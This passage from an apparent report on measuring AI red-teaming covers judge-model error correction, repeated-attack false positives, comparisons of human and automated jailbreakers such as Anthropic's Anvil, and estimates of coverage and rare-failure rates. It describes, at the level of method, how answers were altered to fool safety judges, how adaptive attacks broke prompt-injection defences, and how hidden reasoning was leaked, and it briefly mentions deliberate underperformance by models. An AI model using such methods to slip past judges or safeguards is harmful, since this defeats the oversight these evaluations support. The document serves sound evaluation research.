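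Eiras and colleagues also altered answers to fool the judges, leaving the harmful content in place. WildGuard had been the most accurate judge on ordinary answers, at 93%, but it missed all 50 unsafe answers once they were altered. The HarmBench classifier had been much weaker on stories but withstood these alterations best. Accuracy on ordinary answers therefore doesn't predict how well a judge will perform when someone tries to fool it.

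Evaluators also worry that a judge may favour answers from its own model family. Research on general writing tasks has found that models tend to prefer their own output, but there is little evidence on safety verdicts. In *MultiBreak*, the GPT judge gave its highest ASR to GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3Guard gave its highest to Qwen3-8B, whereas leniency would have lowered those rates. Llama Guard agreed best with people on answers from a Llama model, perhaps because their style was familiar. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini had written all the answers it judged, and it passed every answer about regulated advice and automated decisions. Judges from Meta, Google and Cohere passed nearly all of those answers too, so this may not be favouritism. None of these comparisons was designed to isolate the effect of model family, so a smaller bias remains possible.

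### From the flagged share to the true share

If evaluators know how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can correct its results. Three quantities are needed:

- *q*, the share of all answers that the judge flags as unsafe
- *Se* (sensitivity), the share of unsafe answers that it catches
- *Sp* (specificity), the share of safe answers that it passes

Let *p* be the true share of unsafe answers. The judge correctly flags *Se* × *p* of all the answers. It also wrongly flags a share 1 − *Sp* of the safe ones, which make up 1 − *p* of the total. Adding the two gives the flagged share:

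*q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

*q* = *p* × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*)

and therefore

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

A fairly good judge might catch 90% of unsafe answers and pass 95% of safe ones. If it flags 40% of a model's answers, the true share of unsafe answers is (0.40 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or about 41%. If it flags 6%, the true share is (0.06 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or about 1.2%. The flagged share is nearly right for the first model but about five times the true share for the second.

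When a model is safer, a larger share of the judge's flags are false alarms, because there are fewer unsafe answers to catch and more safe ones to flag by mistake. Out of 1,000 answers from the safer model, about 12 are unsafe, and the judge catches 11 of them. It also flags 5% of the 988 safe answers, or about 49, so more than four in five of its 60 flags are false alarms. The less safe model gives about 412 unsafe answers, and the judge catches 371 of them while wrongly flagging only 29 of the 588 safe answers.

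The next table shows that small uncertainties about the judge matter most for the safest models. It keeps *Se* at 90% and varies *Sp* by one point in each direction.

| Safe answers the judge passes (*Sp*) | True share if it flags 6% | True share if it flags 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0% | 40.5% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| 96% | 2.3% | 41.9% |

The same judge also distorts comparisons between safe models. If it flags 6% of one model's answers and 8% of another's, the second model's rate of unsafe answers seems a third higher. Corrected for the judge's errors, the rates are 1.2% and 3.5%, so the second is about three times the first. But if the judge's specificity differs slightly between the two models, there may be no real difference.

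A very low flagged share, *q*, is easier to interpret because it includes any false alarms. If a judge flags fewer than 1% of answers, it cannot be wrongly flagging much more than 1% of the safe ones. In Scale AI's September 2026 cybersecurity test, the judge flagged fewer than 1% of answers from each of the two best models, so false alarms could not have raised those two rates by more than about one percentage point. The judge could still have missed unsafe answers.

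The formula works only if *Se* and *Sp* describe the answers under test. Llama Guard's false-alarm rate in *MultiBreak* ranged from 0% on GPT-4.1-mini to 60% on the DeepSeek model, so a correction based on one model would be badly wrong for the other. When *Se* + *Sp* is close to 1, the judge is hardly better than chance. The formula then divides by a number near zero, which greatly magnifies any error in *q*. A negative result means the assumed specificity is too low for these answers or the flagged share happened to be low by chance.

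### False positives in repeated attacks

Repeated tries raise the attack success rate (ASR) because they give the target more chances to fail and the judge more chances to flag a safe answer by mistake. Suppose the target always answers safely and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. The chance of at least one false success is about 10% in 10 independent tries and about 63% in 100 (1 − 0.99^100). An attacker who made 100 tries at each of 100 requests would therefore report an ASR of about 63%. Reducing the judge's false-positive rate to 0.1% would lower the ASR to about 10%, but making 1,000 tries per request would raise it to about 63% again.

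Repetition may add fewer false successes than this calculation predicts, because the tries are not fully independent. A judge may wrongly flag nearly every answer to one request and none to another.

AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts against the two models, based on 7,826 harmful goals. In a study with 200,000 attempts, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000 would count about 200 failed attacks as successes. If the model rarely fails, these false successes could easily outnumber the real ones.

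*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows the effect in a comparison of attacks. One method, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. On one small target model, it had the highest ASR before correction. The researchers then multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. Best-of-N fell to last place, so anyone relying on the uncorrected figures would have misjudged which attack was the most dangerous.

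The study also followed several attacks as they repeatedly revised their inputs. Human raters did not find that the answers became consistently more harmful. Some apparent progress in attack research may therefore come from getting better at triggering judges' mistakes.

Developers can make a similar mistake when they use a judge to choose a defence. Li and colleagues tested ways of altering a model's internal activity to make its output safer. In a test with 20 requests, one setting lowered the unsafe share of outputs by 65 percentage points, more than the setting they eventually chose. When the researchers read the outputs, they found repetitive and irrelevant text. The judge had probably passed it because nonsense contains no usable harmful information, so its verdicts may have been correct even though the defence had made the model useless.

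### Panels of judges

A panel of judges should reduce errors if its members make different mistakes. If three judges each wrongly flag 5% of safe answers, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will wrongly flag only about 0.7%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels agreed better with people and were less sensitive to irrelevant features, especially when the researchers chose members with those features in mind. But even the best panels remained sensitive to them.

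Judges often fail on the same answers, which limits how far their verdicts can be trusted. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous about some requests and still disagreed with people. The paper also measured a judge's accuracy on answers that all the others had got wrong. Judges that were right 51% to 59% of the time overall were right on only 17% to 30% of these. If their errors had been independent, accuracy would have stayed the same. The answers had already passed through one automatic judge, which probably selected for shared mistakes, but the same selection happens whenever a search keeps what a judge has flagged.

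A vote also hides differences in the judges' standards. On regulated advice, a panel of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' six judges would usually have outvoted Claude Haiku 4.5, even though a regulator might share its position that a model should not give such advice. The evaluators would have settled a policy question by choosing which models to put on the panel. Disagreement among the judges is more useful as a reason for a person to read the answer, though this would still miss answers on which every judge makes the same mistake.

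### Judges from another family

Using a judge from a different company than the target is an easy precaution against favouritism. It also avoids a more basic problem, which is that the gap in training that led a model to produce a kind of harm can also stop it from recognising that harm. But a different family does not guarantee independent errors, since developers often train on similar data and the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* still shared many failures. The results from *MultiBreak* also suggest that a judge may be less accurate on a style of answer it has rarely encountered. The evaluator needs to check each candidate judge, whatever its family, against human labels on the target's own answers.

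### Human-labelled calibration samples

A calibration sample is a set of answers, labelled by both people and the judge, that provides the values of *Se* and *Sp* for the correction. It should come from the same target, attacks, languages and subjects as the evaluation, because the judge's error rates can change with each of them. The correction can only estimate the rate that the people who labelled the sample would have found. If those people disagree, the corrected rate reflects one of several possible standards.

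The sample may also need to be large. Suppose people identify 200 safe answers and the judge wrongly flags 10 of them. The best estimate of *Sp* is 95%, with a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus three points. For the model with 6% of its answers flagged, the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 4.5%. With 2,000 safe answers, the margin shrinks to about one point and the range to zero to 2.3%. For the model with 40% flagged, 200 safe answers would be plenty.

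A shortcut is to have people read only the flagged answers. For the safer model, they would read 60 of the 1,000 answers and find 11 that were unsafe. This removes the false alarms without an estimate of *Sp*, and it suits attacks that search through thousands of candidates. However, it does not find unsafe answers that the judge missed. The 940 unflagged answers contain only about one unsafe answer, so a random check of 100 of them would probably find nothing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not label any unflagged answers, so its corrected ASRs leave out any unsafe answers the judge missed.

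The same researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged answer has an independent 20% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful rises from 20% with one answer to 67% with five, though this doesn't show which one is harmful. Collecting more flagged answers doesn't help if the judge consistently misreads answers to that request.

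They also suggest testing models only on requests that judges handle well. Keeping only the 41 most reliably judged of their original 100 requests raised average accuracy to 70%. But harms that are hard to recognise, such as subtle propaganda, are the most likely to drop out of the test.

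## Who finds more failures when people and machines test the same system?

In October 2025, an automated search and the best individual contestant did about equally well against the same defences. By November 2026, Anthropic's automated system was finding worse failures than the company's human testers in almost every test, although people had used more kinds of attack. These results depend heavily on what counts as one attacker, because a table can list a crowd, a single person or a program running many copies of itself as one attacker.

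### Users who chose their own method

An early comparison, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from a website where people practise breaking language models. Dreadnode, a security company that builds tools for attacking and testing AI systems, runs the site. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, though only 5.2% of users automated anything. On some challenges that needed creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were often about five times as fast as automated approaches.

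The company has a commercial interest in automation, but the larger problem is that users chose their own method. People who can write a program to attack a model are probably more skilled than the average user. If skilled users solved 70% of challenges whichever method they used, everyone else solved 47%, and only skilled users automated, the figures would be almost the same as those reported even though automation made no difference. Some users may also have automated an attack only after finding a promising idea by hand, and their success would still be counted as automated.

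### Twelve defences, a search and a crowd

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attack methods they chose themselves. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The designers of most of these defences had reported an attack success rate (ASR) near zero. They had typically tested them with either a fixed list of attacks that had worked on older models or a general search program that had little computing power and was not adapted to the defence.

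For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the adaptive method they thought most likely to work and gave it a large budget. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring system.

Two of the defences try to keep a model focused on its user's task when it reads untrusted material. The fixed attacks supplied with AgentDojo, the simulated office and travel environment, had an ASR as low as 1% against them. An adaptive search raised the ASR above 95% for both defences. Human contestants made 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. For these defences, whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive mattered far more than whether they came from people or machines.

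The contest had more than 500 participants, and 29 of its scenarios allowed a direct comparison with the automated search. At least one contestant succeeded on every scenario. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries each, and the best contestant who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

A scenario counted as broken if anyone in the crowd broke it, so the crowd's perfect score is not comparable with the search's 69%. A crowd can get a perfect score this way even if its members nearly always fail. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of breaking a given scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, and the crowd would have an 83% chance of breaking all 29.

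The search would also succeed more often if it were run several times. If each run had a 69% chance of success on a scenario, three independent runs would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Real runs would probably gain less, because a program tends to fail repeatedly on the same scenarios. A crowd has an advantage here because contestants differ more from one another than copies of one program do. To measure that advantage, researchers would need to compare the crowd with many varied searches that made the same total number of attempts.

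Comparing the search with the best individual is closer to a one-on-one contest. The search broke 20 of the 29 scenarios, and the best person broke about 22. But the researchers identified the best person after seeing the results, so that person's score probably includes some luck. If 20 equally skilled people each had a 60% chance of breaking each scenario, the highest score among them would average about 77%. The figures are therefore consistent with the search being as good as a very strong contestant and better than a typical one.

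Nasr and colleagues nevertheless considered people the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence. They contrasted this with earlier research on image recognition, where simple algorithms that needed little computation had beaten human attackers. Automated attacks on language models were slower and needed more computation, and expert humans routinely outperformed them.

In December 2025, *Automated Red-Teaming Framework for Large Language Model Security Assessment* reported that an automated system found 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, at 3.9 times the rate of manual testing by experts. A faster method has a higher discovery rate even if both methods would eventually find the same problems. The rate also depends on how the evaluators merge duplicates.

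### Anthropic's Anvil

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method that could match all its bug-bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that it met this goal on 6 October, about three months early. In November, it published an account of the system, Anvil. The Chinese technology news outlet 智东西 (Zhidongxi) summarised that account in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

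Anvil runs many independent copies of Claude in parallel. Each copy talks to the target and revises its approach after every reply. Anthropic compared Anvil with people in three fields.

| Field | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological weapons:** 8 questions and 3 generations of classifier, or 24 pairs | Best bounty submission for each pair, from weeks or months of testing | More severe result in 23 pairs, equal in 1, within 24 to 48 hours |
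| **Hacking:** 6 tasks and 4 model endpoints, or 24 pairs | Tried 22 pairs and reported success in 11, of which 2 met Anthropic's strict rule | Success in all 24, the first in each after 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| **Leaks of hidden reasoning** | First substantial leak after about 102,200 requests | First substantial leak after 435 requests |

#### Biology

In one of the biology bounties, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil also did better than people when Anthropic compared them at the same number of requests, so its advantage did not come only from making more attempts. Anthropic also compared the two best candidates for universal jailbreaks that people found with three that Anvil found. Anvil's had higher average and maximum severity.

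A score of 23 wins and one tie is too one-sided to be luck, even though the 24 comparisons are not independent. A weakness in one classifier may expose several questions at once, and successive classifiers may share weaknesses. But even if only the eight questions were independent, and the two attackers were equally good, the same one would win all eight less than 1% of the time.

The times are harder to compare because the 430 hours are the testers' combined working time, while the 24 to 48 hours are elapsed time during which many copies of Claude worked at once. Spread over seven weeks, 430 hours is about 61 hours a week, or one and a half full-time jobs. That is less than a tenth of the estimated 4,720 hours that testers spent on Anthropic's prototype classifiers in the earlier bounty. The total human effort was larger, since the 24 pairs drew on several bounties held between April and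 September 2026, but a single bounty of this size is a modest test of what people can do.

#### Hacking

The hacking tests required the target model to carry out an attack in a simulated environment without triggering its safeguards. Outside experts reported success in 11 of the 22 pairs they tried. Anthropic examined the records and found that in nine of the 11, the experts had used a second model with weak or no safeguards to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic's rule required the target model to complete every step itself, so only two successes counted.

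The strict rule is right for measuring a safeguard, because a result obtained with another model's help shows little about whether the protected model would have done the work. It is less suitable for measuring real-world danger, because an attacker can combine any models available. Of the pairs they tried, the experts succeeded on 50% under the loose rule and 9% under the strict one. Anvil scored 100% under both, so it leads either way, but by much more under the strict rule. If the experts did not know about the strict rule while they worked, the 9% understates how well they could have met it.

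Two expert teams also failed at the broader goal of finding a universal jailbreak for either of two Anthropic models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, in over 225 hours and 42,000 requests.

#### Leaks of hidden reasoning

The third comparison concerned a model's hidden reasoning, the working it produces before an answer, which Anthropic does not show to users. Human experts needed 235 times as many requests as Anvil to find the first substantial leak. 智东西 also reports that they took a little over 27 hours to find it, an average of more than one request per second. That is too fast to type by hand, so the experts must have used programs to send requests, which makes this a comparison between automation directed by people and automation directed by Claude.

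The number of requests is also a poor measure of the experts' efficiency. Someone whose script can send thousands of requests an hour has little reason to limit them, unless each one is expensive or might get the account blocked. The experts sent about 2.04 million requests in total and Anvil about 132,000, and the most severe leaks each found were similar. Anvil had a clearer advantage in breadth. It had succeeded on at least 38 of the 76 tasks by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak.

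### Fewer kinds of attack

Anthropic also compared the strategies that people and Anvil used in the biology tests. It took samples of both sets of attack records, had Claude describe each attack, and sorted the descriptions into 54 groups. Of these, 30 included attacks by both people and Anvil, 18 included only human attacks, and 6 included only Anvil attacks.

| | Used by people | Not used by people | Total |
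|---|---|---|---|
| **Used by Anvil** | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| **Not used by Anvil** | 18 | unknown | |
| **Total** | 48 | | |

People therefore used 48 kinds of attack and Anvil used 36. Anvil reproduced 30 of the 48 human strategies (63%), so a developer who had replaced the bounties with Anvil would have missed the other 18. Those 30 shared strategies made up 83% of Anvil's total. The table cannot show how many strategies both sides missed.

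The strategies that only people used were less effective, with a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil used. Anvil also had the higher average score in 21 of the 30 shared groups. Anvil may have tried some of the human strategies and abandoned them because they did not work well, or the people who thought of them may have lacked the time or skill to develop them. The second possibility matters more for safety, because an automated system could develop a person's half-finished idea into something dangerous.

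The counts also depend on how finely Claude divided the strategies. If it had split one of Anvil's groups into four and merged some of the human ones, the difference in breadth could have disappeared. The attacker and the sorter were both versions of Claude, which might make the sorter better at noticing distinctions within Anvil's attacks than within human ones. Anthropic could test this by having people sort a sample of attacks without knowing whether a person or Anvil wrote each one, then measuring their agreement with Claude.

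The difference in breadth could also come from the number of attackers. The bounties brought together people with different backgrounds, while Anvil ran many copies of one model. As with the crowd in the 2025 contest, the 48 human strategies are a group total, and probably no single tester used them all.

### The developer's advantages

Anthropic built Anvil, ran the comparison and decided what counted as a severe result. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) points out that Anthropic presented no independent validation. Anthropic had published its standard eight months earlier, which made it harder to choose a favourable one afterwards. But the standard was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's, which leaves plenty of room for judgement.

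Severity is particularly hard to compare. In its proposal for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic acknowledges that developers have no agreed framework for describing their severity. Bounty participants may also have had less reason to maximise severity. They may have moved on once an answer passed, as in the 2025 public demonstration, while an automated system can keep improving it. If so, Anvil won some comparisons because it continued after the first success, not because it was better at breaking the classifier.

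Anvil could also observe more than an ordinary user can. According to 智东西, Anthropic's previous automated system had no tools for probing the classifiers' scores or exploring complex strategies. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 hacking tasks, while the older system completed 75. Some of that improvement may come from seeing more of the target, and a person who could see the same scores might improve as well. Anthropic similarly concluded from its work with US and UK government testers that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. If the bounty participants in 2026 did not have the scores, the comparison measured differences in access as well as skill.

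The attacking copies of Claude ran without the safeguards in the public version. When Anthropic switched these on, they blocked up to 97% of the test sessions, most of them at the first request. Anvil's results still show what a developer can find before release, but its speed is a poor estimate of how quickly an outsider with public tools would break the same system. An outsider could use an open model with its safeguards removed, though probably with less success, because Anvil performed better when the underlying Claude model was more capable.

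Researchers can also supply Anvil with opening strategies. If some of these came from earlier bounty reports, people had already done part of the work credited to Anvil in the comparison. That would matter to a developer deciding whether to end the bounties, but not to one who only wants to find failures.

Anthropic used Anvil to assess successive versions of the safeguard against reasoning leaks, and as the safeguard became harder for Anvil to break, it also became harder for real users to break. This is some evidence that Anvil measures something real. The number of requests Anvil needed to reach a substantial leak in half its sessions rose from 2,631 to 9,003 for Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1. Over the same period, the success rate of real users' attempts to extract hidden reasoning fell from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1 and from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5. Anthropic made other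 improvements at the same time, so the fall cannot be credited entirely to Anvil.

The same series shows again that a fixed test can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. When Anthropic replayed stored attacks, the share that the safeguard missed fell almost 80-fold, from 31.5% to 0.4%. Anvil, which could adapt, still got through, but it needed three to three and a half times as many requests as before.

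### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on success rates that cannot be compared. Two rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and the method of measurement is valid for both.

The first condition fails if the two sides count success differently, as in the hacking tests, or if one has more tries. It can also fail when the two sides pursue different goals. People in a contest usually choose what to attack, while a program may work through a list evenly. In this invented example, people are better than the machine at both easy and hard goals:

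| | ASR on easy goals | ASR on hard goals | Share of attempts on hard goals | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 40% | 10% | 80% | 16% |
| **Machine** | 35% | 5% | 50% | 20% |

The machine still has the higher overall rate, because people spent most of their attempts on the hard goals. Evaluators can avoid this distortion by reporting a rate for each goal, or by giving every goal the same weight for both people and machines. Anthropic's biology comparison handled the problem well by comparing results within each pair of question and classifier.

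The second condition is that the judge must be equally accurate on human and machine attacks. Suppose 10% of the attacks on each side succeed, and the judge catches 90% of those successes. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the failed human attacks and 12% of the failed machine attacks, the measured ASR will be about 11% for people and 20% for the machine. Such a difference in false-flag rates is plausible if the machine used a judge's scores to guide its search.

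A fair comparison requires the same judge for every result, but that alone is not enough. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), AI4I's study of Anthropic's models, used a panel of five models to re-examine every apparent jailbreak of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five agreed. A difference between the three models therefore cannot come from a change of judge, but it could still come from the panel making more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, as Llama Guard did in *MultiBreak*.

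Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, each largely on the benchmark its designers had used, and they warn that the resulting attack success rates (ASRs) are not comparable between defences. A 98% ASR against one and 96% against another would not show which is weaker. Each rate can still be compared with the one the defence's designers reported on the same benchmark, but only to judge whether the defence withstands a stronger attacker.

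### A fair match

A fair comparison between people and a machine would test both on the same unchanging system, with new goals that neither side had practised on. Before starting, both sides would receive the exact rule for success, the same description of the safeguards, the same library of past attacks and the same access to the classifiers' scores. Judges would score the answers without knowing which side had obtained them, and people would check a sample from each side.

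The budget is harder to equalise, because the winner can depend on whether both sides get equal hours, equal requests or equal money. Suppose a person breaks a system after ten hours and 200 requests, while a program does it in one hour with 5,000 requests. The program is ten times as fast but uses 25 times as many requests. A developer with two days before a release would care more about the hours. An attacker would care more about the requests if the provider bans accounts after repeated suspicious messages. Evaluators can cover both cases by publishing running totals of the distinct failures found against hours, requests and money.

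The number of attackers also needs to match the question. Evaluators who want to know whether the machine is better than a skilled tester could compare a typical run with a typical expert and report the spread for both. If they want to know whether it could replace a bounty, they would compare many runs with the whole crowd, preferably using several attacking models, because copies of one model may miss the same failures.

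Adding a third team of people who use the automated system would make the comparison more realistic. Nasr and colleagues note that attackers in conventional computer security use automated tools, but people still devise most of the new attacks. The experts in Anthropic's tests similarly used programs to send requests and other models to write code. If the combined team found failures that neither people nor the machine had found alone, a developer who had tested with only one of them would have underestimated the risk.

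## How much do the tests leave unseen?

Coverage is the share of possible kinds of failure that a set of tests has probed. Nobody has a complete list of possible failures, so evaluators can't calculate coverage directly. Instead, they count the filled cells in a grid of harms and strategies, count distinct groups of successful tests, or estimate how much of the model's real use the tests represent.

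These measures can give very different impressions of the same tests. Suppose the evaluators of a travel-booking assistant run tests for all 12 combinations of four harms and three styles of attack, which fills 100% of their grid. Sixty of the attacks succeed, and these fall into six groups. But every test is a single message in English. If 70% of real conversations are in English and 40% of those consist of a single message, the tests match only 28% of real conversations in language and length.

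### Cells in a grid

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which keep instructions, memories and add-on skills between sessions. It used a grid of 108 cells, one for each combination of nine kinds of harm and 12 attack strategies. An unguided test generator tends to concentrate on a few familiar cells, so the researchers counted the tests in each cell and directed the generator towards those with fewer.

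They also distinguished two stages of attack (planting a malicious instruction in the assistant's files and triggering it later) and five kinds of file, which turns the 108 cells into 1,080. Their benchmark has 330 cases, enough to fill every cell of the smaller grid but at most 31% of the larger one. A coverage percentage therefore means little unless the evaluators also publish the grid.

Evaluators also need to define what fills a cell. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, give a fuller account of the automated system that found 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B. Human experts with the same number of queries found 12. The system also achieved full coverage of six categories of failure, which included data theft, misuse of tools and deliberate underperformance. The researchers defined coverage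 as follows:

coverage = categories with at least one result above the detection threshold ÷ all categories

Under this definition, six successes are enough for full coverage, and a false alarm counts as much as a real failure. A category in which a million tests found nothing would count as uncovered, so a safe model would look like an untested one. Reporting the number of tests and failures in each category would avoid this confusion.

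Neither number reflects harms that are missing from the grid. For example, none of the six categories includes bad medical advice, so the system could have achieved full coverage without detecting that a model gave patients dangerous advice.

### Groups of successful tests

Evaluators can group successful tests by similarity without listing the harms in advance. The number of groups depends on how finely they sort. Rainbow Teaming's 1,024 attacks, for example, formed between 5 and 38 groups. Because the number also has no natural maximum, evaluators who find six groups can't tell whether they have found nearly all of a model's weaknesses or a small fraction of them.

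Alan Turing and I. J. Good's standard estimate partly solves the second problem. The chance that the next success will belong to a new group is roughly the number of groups with only one member divided by the number of successes. If three of the travel assistant's six groups have one member each, that chance is about 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. If every group has ten members, the estimate is zero.

However, the estimate applies only to further tests of the same kind. A generator that keeps repeating one theme will produce few groups with a single member, so the search will look nearly complete even though a different generator, or a person, might find a new group within an hour.

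### Share of real use

To measure how well tests represent real use, evaluators need a sample of what users do. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released RealityTest, a benchmark that checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The institute based the questions on how real users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech.

Measuring the share of real use that tests cover can hide serious risks, because it gives common uses the most weight. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns a dangerous subject, leaving that subject out of the tests lowers coverage by only 0.01 percentage points. Real use also changes after release, as users find new purposes for a model and attackers learn what works.

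### What a clean run proves

Suppose a model passes *n* independent tests and its true failure rate is *p*. The chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, statisticians usually set the chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

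*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The true rate is below this value with 95% confidence. The same reasoning gives the limit of 3 ÷ *T* for *T* hours of red-teaming. The table applies it to a model that handles a million conversations a day.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 |

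A single failure raises the limit from about 3 ÷ *n* to about 4.7 ÷ *n*. A judge that misses unsafe answers also raises it. If the judge catches only half of them, the limit after a run with no detected failures is about 6 ÷ *n*, because each test had only half the chance of exposing a failure.

The limit applies to real use only if the evaluators drew the tests at random from real use. Suppose 300 English tests find no failures, but 10% of real requests are in another language, in which the model fails 20% of the time. The overall failure rate is then at least 2%, twice the 1% limit the evaluators calculated. Their calculation is correct, but only for requests like the ones they tested.

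The tests must also be independent. Three hundred tests made from 30 templates may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, and 30 tests without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of 10%. Deliberate attacks are harsher than ordinary use, since most users aren't trying to break the model. Withstanding them is encouraging, but it doesn't put a limit on how often future attacks will succeed, because attackers may use methods the evaluators never tried.

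### Forecasting failures before they happen

Even three million tests are few compared with the billions of requests that the largest services handle each day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict rare failures from much smaller tests. It estimates each request's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a harmful request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, the probability is 0.1%, and a single test would almost certainly miss the behaviour.

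A larger set of requests will usually contain a riskier one, and the researchers found that the highest probability tends to grow in a regular way. For example, if that probability is written as 10^−*x*, *x* might be 4 for 100 requests (0.01%) and 3 for 1,000 (0.1%), a reduction of a quarter. The method assumes that *x* will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests, to 2.25 for 10,000 (about 0.6%) and 1.7 for 100,000 (about 2%). In practice, the researchers converted each probability *p* to −log(−log *p*), fitted a straight line to the values for the ten riskiest requests and extended it.

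They tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was still about fifty-fold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

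Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular text, because this takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues also collected many answers to each request and checked them for useful instructions. They tried to predict whether the riskiest request in a larger set would work more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

The forecasts assume that real requests come from the same source as the test requests. This may be reasonable for ordinary users if the developer has records from an earlier model or a trial release. It is much less reasonable for attackers, who change their requests in response to the model. The forecasts also extend by a factor of at most 1,000, because checking longer ones would have taken millions of requests.

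### Rare answers from a model that seems safe

Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 by repetition takes tens of thousands of answers per request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way. They altered the target to create a version that misbehaves more often, collected answers from that version, and gave each answer a weight:

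weight = probability that the original writes this answer ÷ probability that the altered version writes it

The estimated risk is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of answers sampled. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered version are harmful, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to write each of them, so each has a weight of 0.0001. The estimate is 100 × 0.0001 ÷ 500, or one in 50,000. Five hundred answers from the original would almost certainly include no harmful ones.

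The estimates agreed with those from simple repetition but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Evaluators need a copy of a model to alter it in this way, so outsiders can't use the method on a closed model. The researchers tested the method only on single messages and on models that don't reason before answering.

To show why such estimates matter, they gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak and compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

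| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these successes are probably false alarms by the judge, but Olmo's low figure limits how many. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers was a false alarm. That rate would account for only about 18 percentage points of Llama 3.1 8B's 74%, unless the judge was less accurate on Llama's answers.

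Small changes in wording had a large effect. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. On one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest wording. An estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when users word the same request differently.

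Estimates for many wordings are more useful. The researchers used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. However, they split the collection at random, so both parts would have contained versions of the same original requests. The experiment shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but it is a weaker test of whether the method can do the same for new subjects.

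### Estimating what everyone missed

When two teams have tested the same system, evaluators can estimate how many kinds of failure it has by using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The ecologists catch some fish, mark them and release them. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

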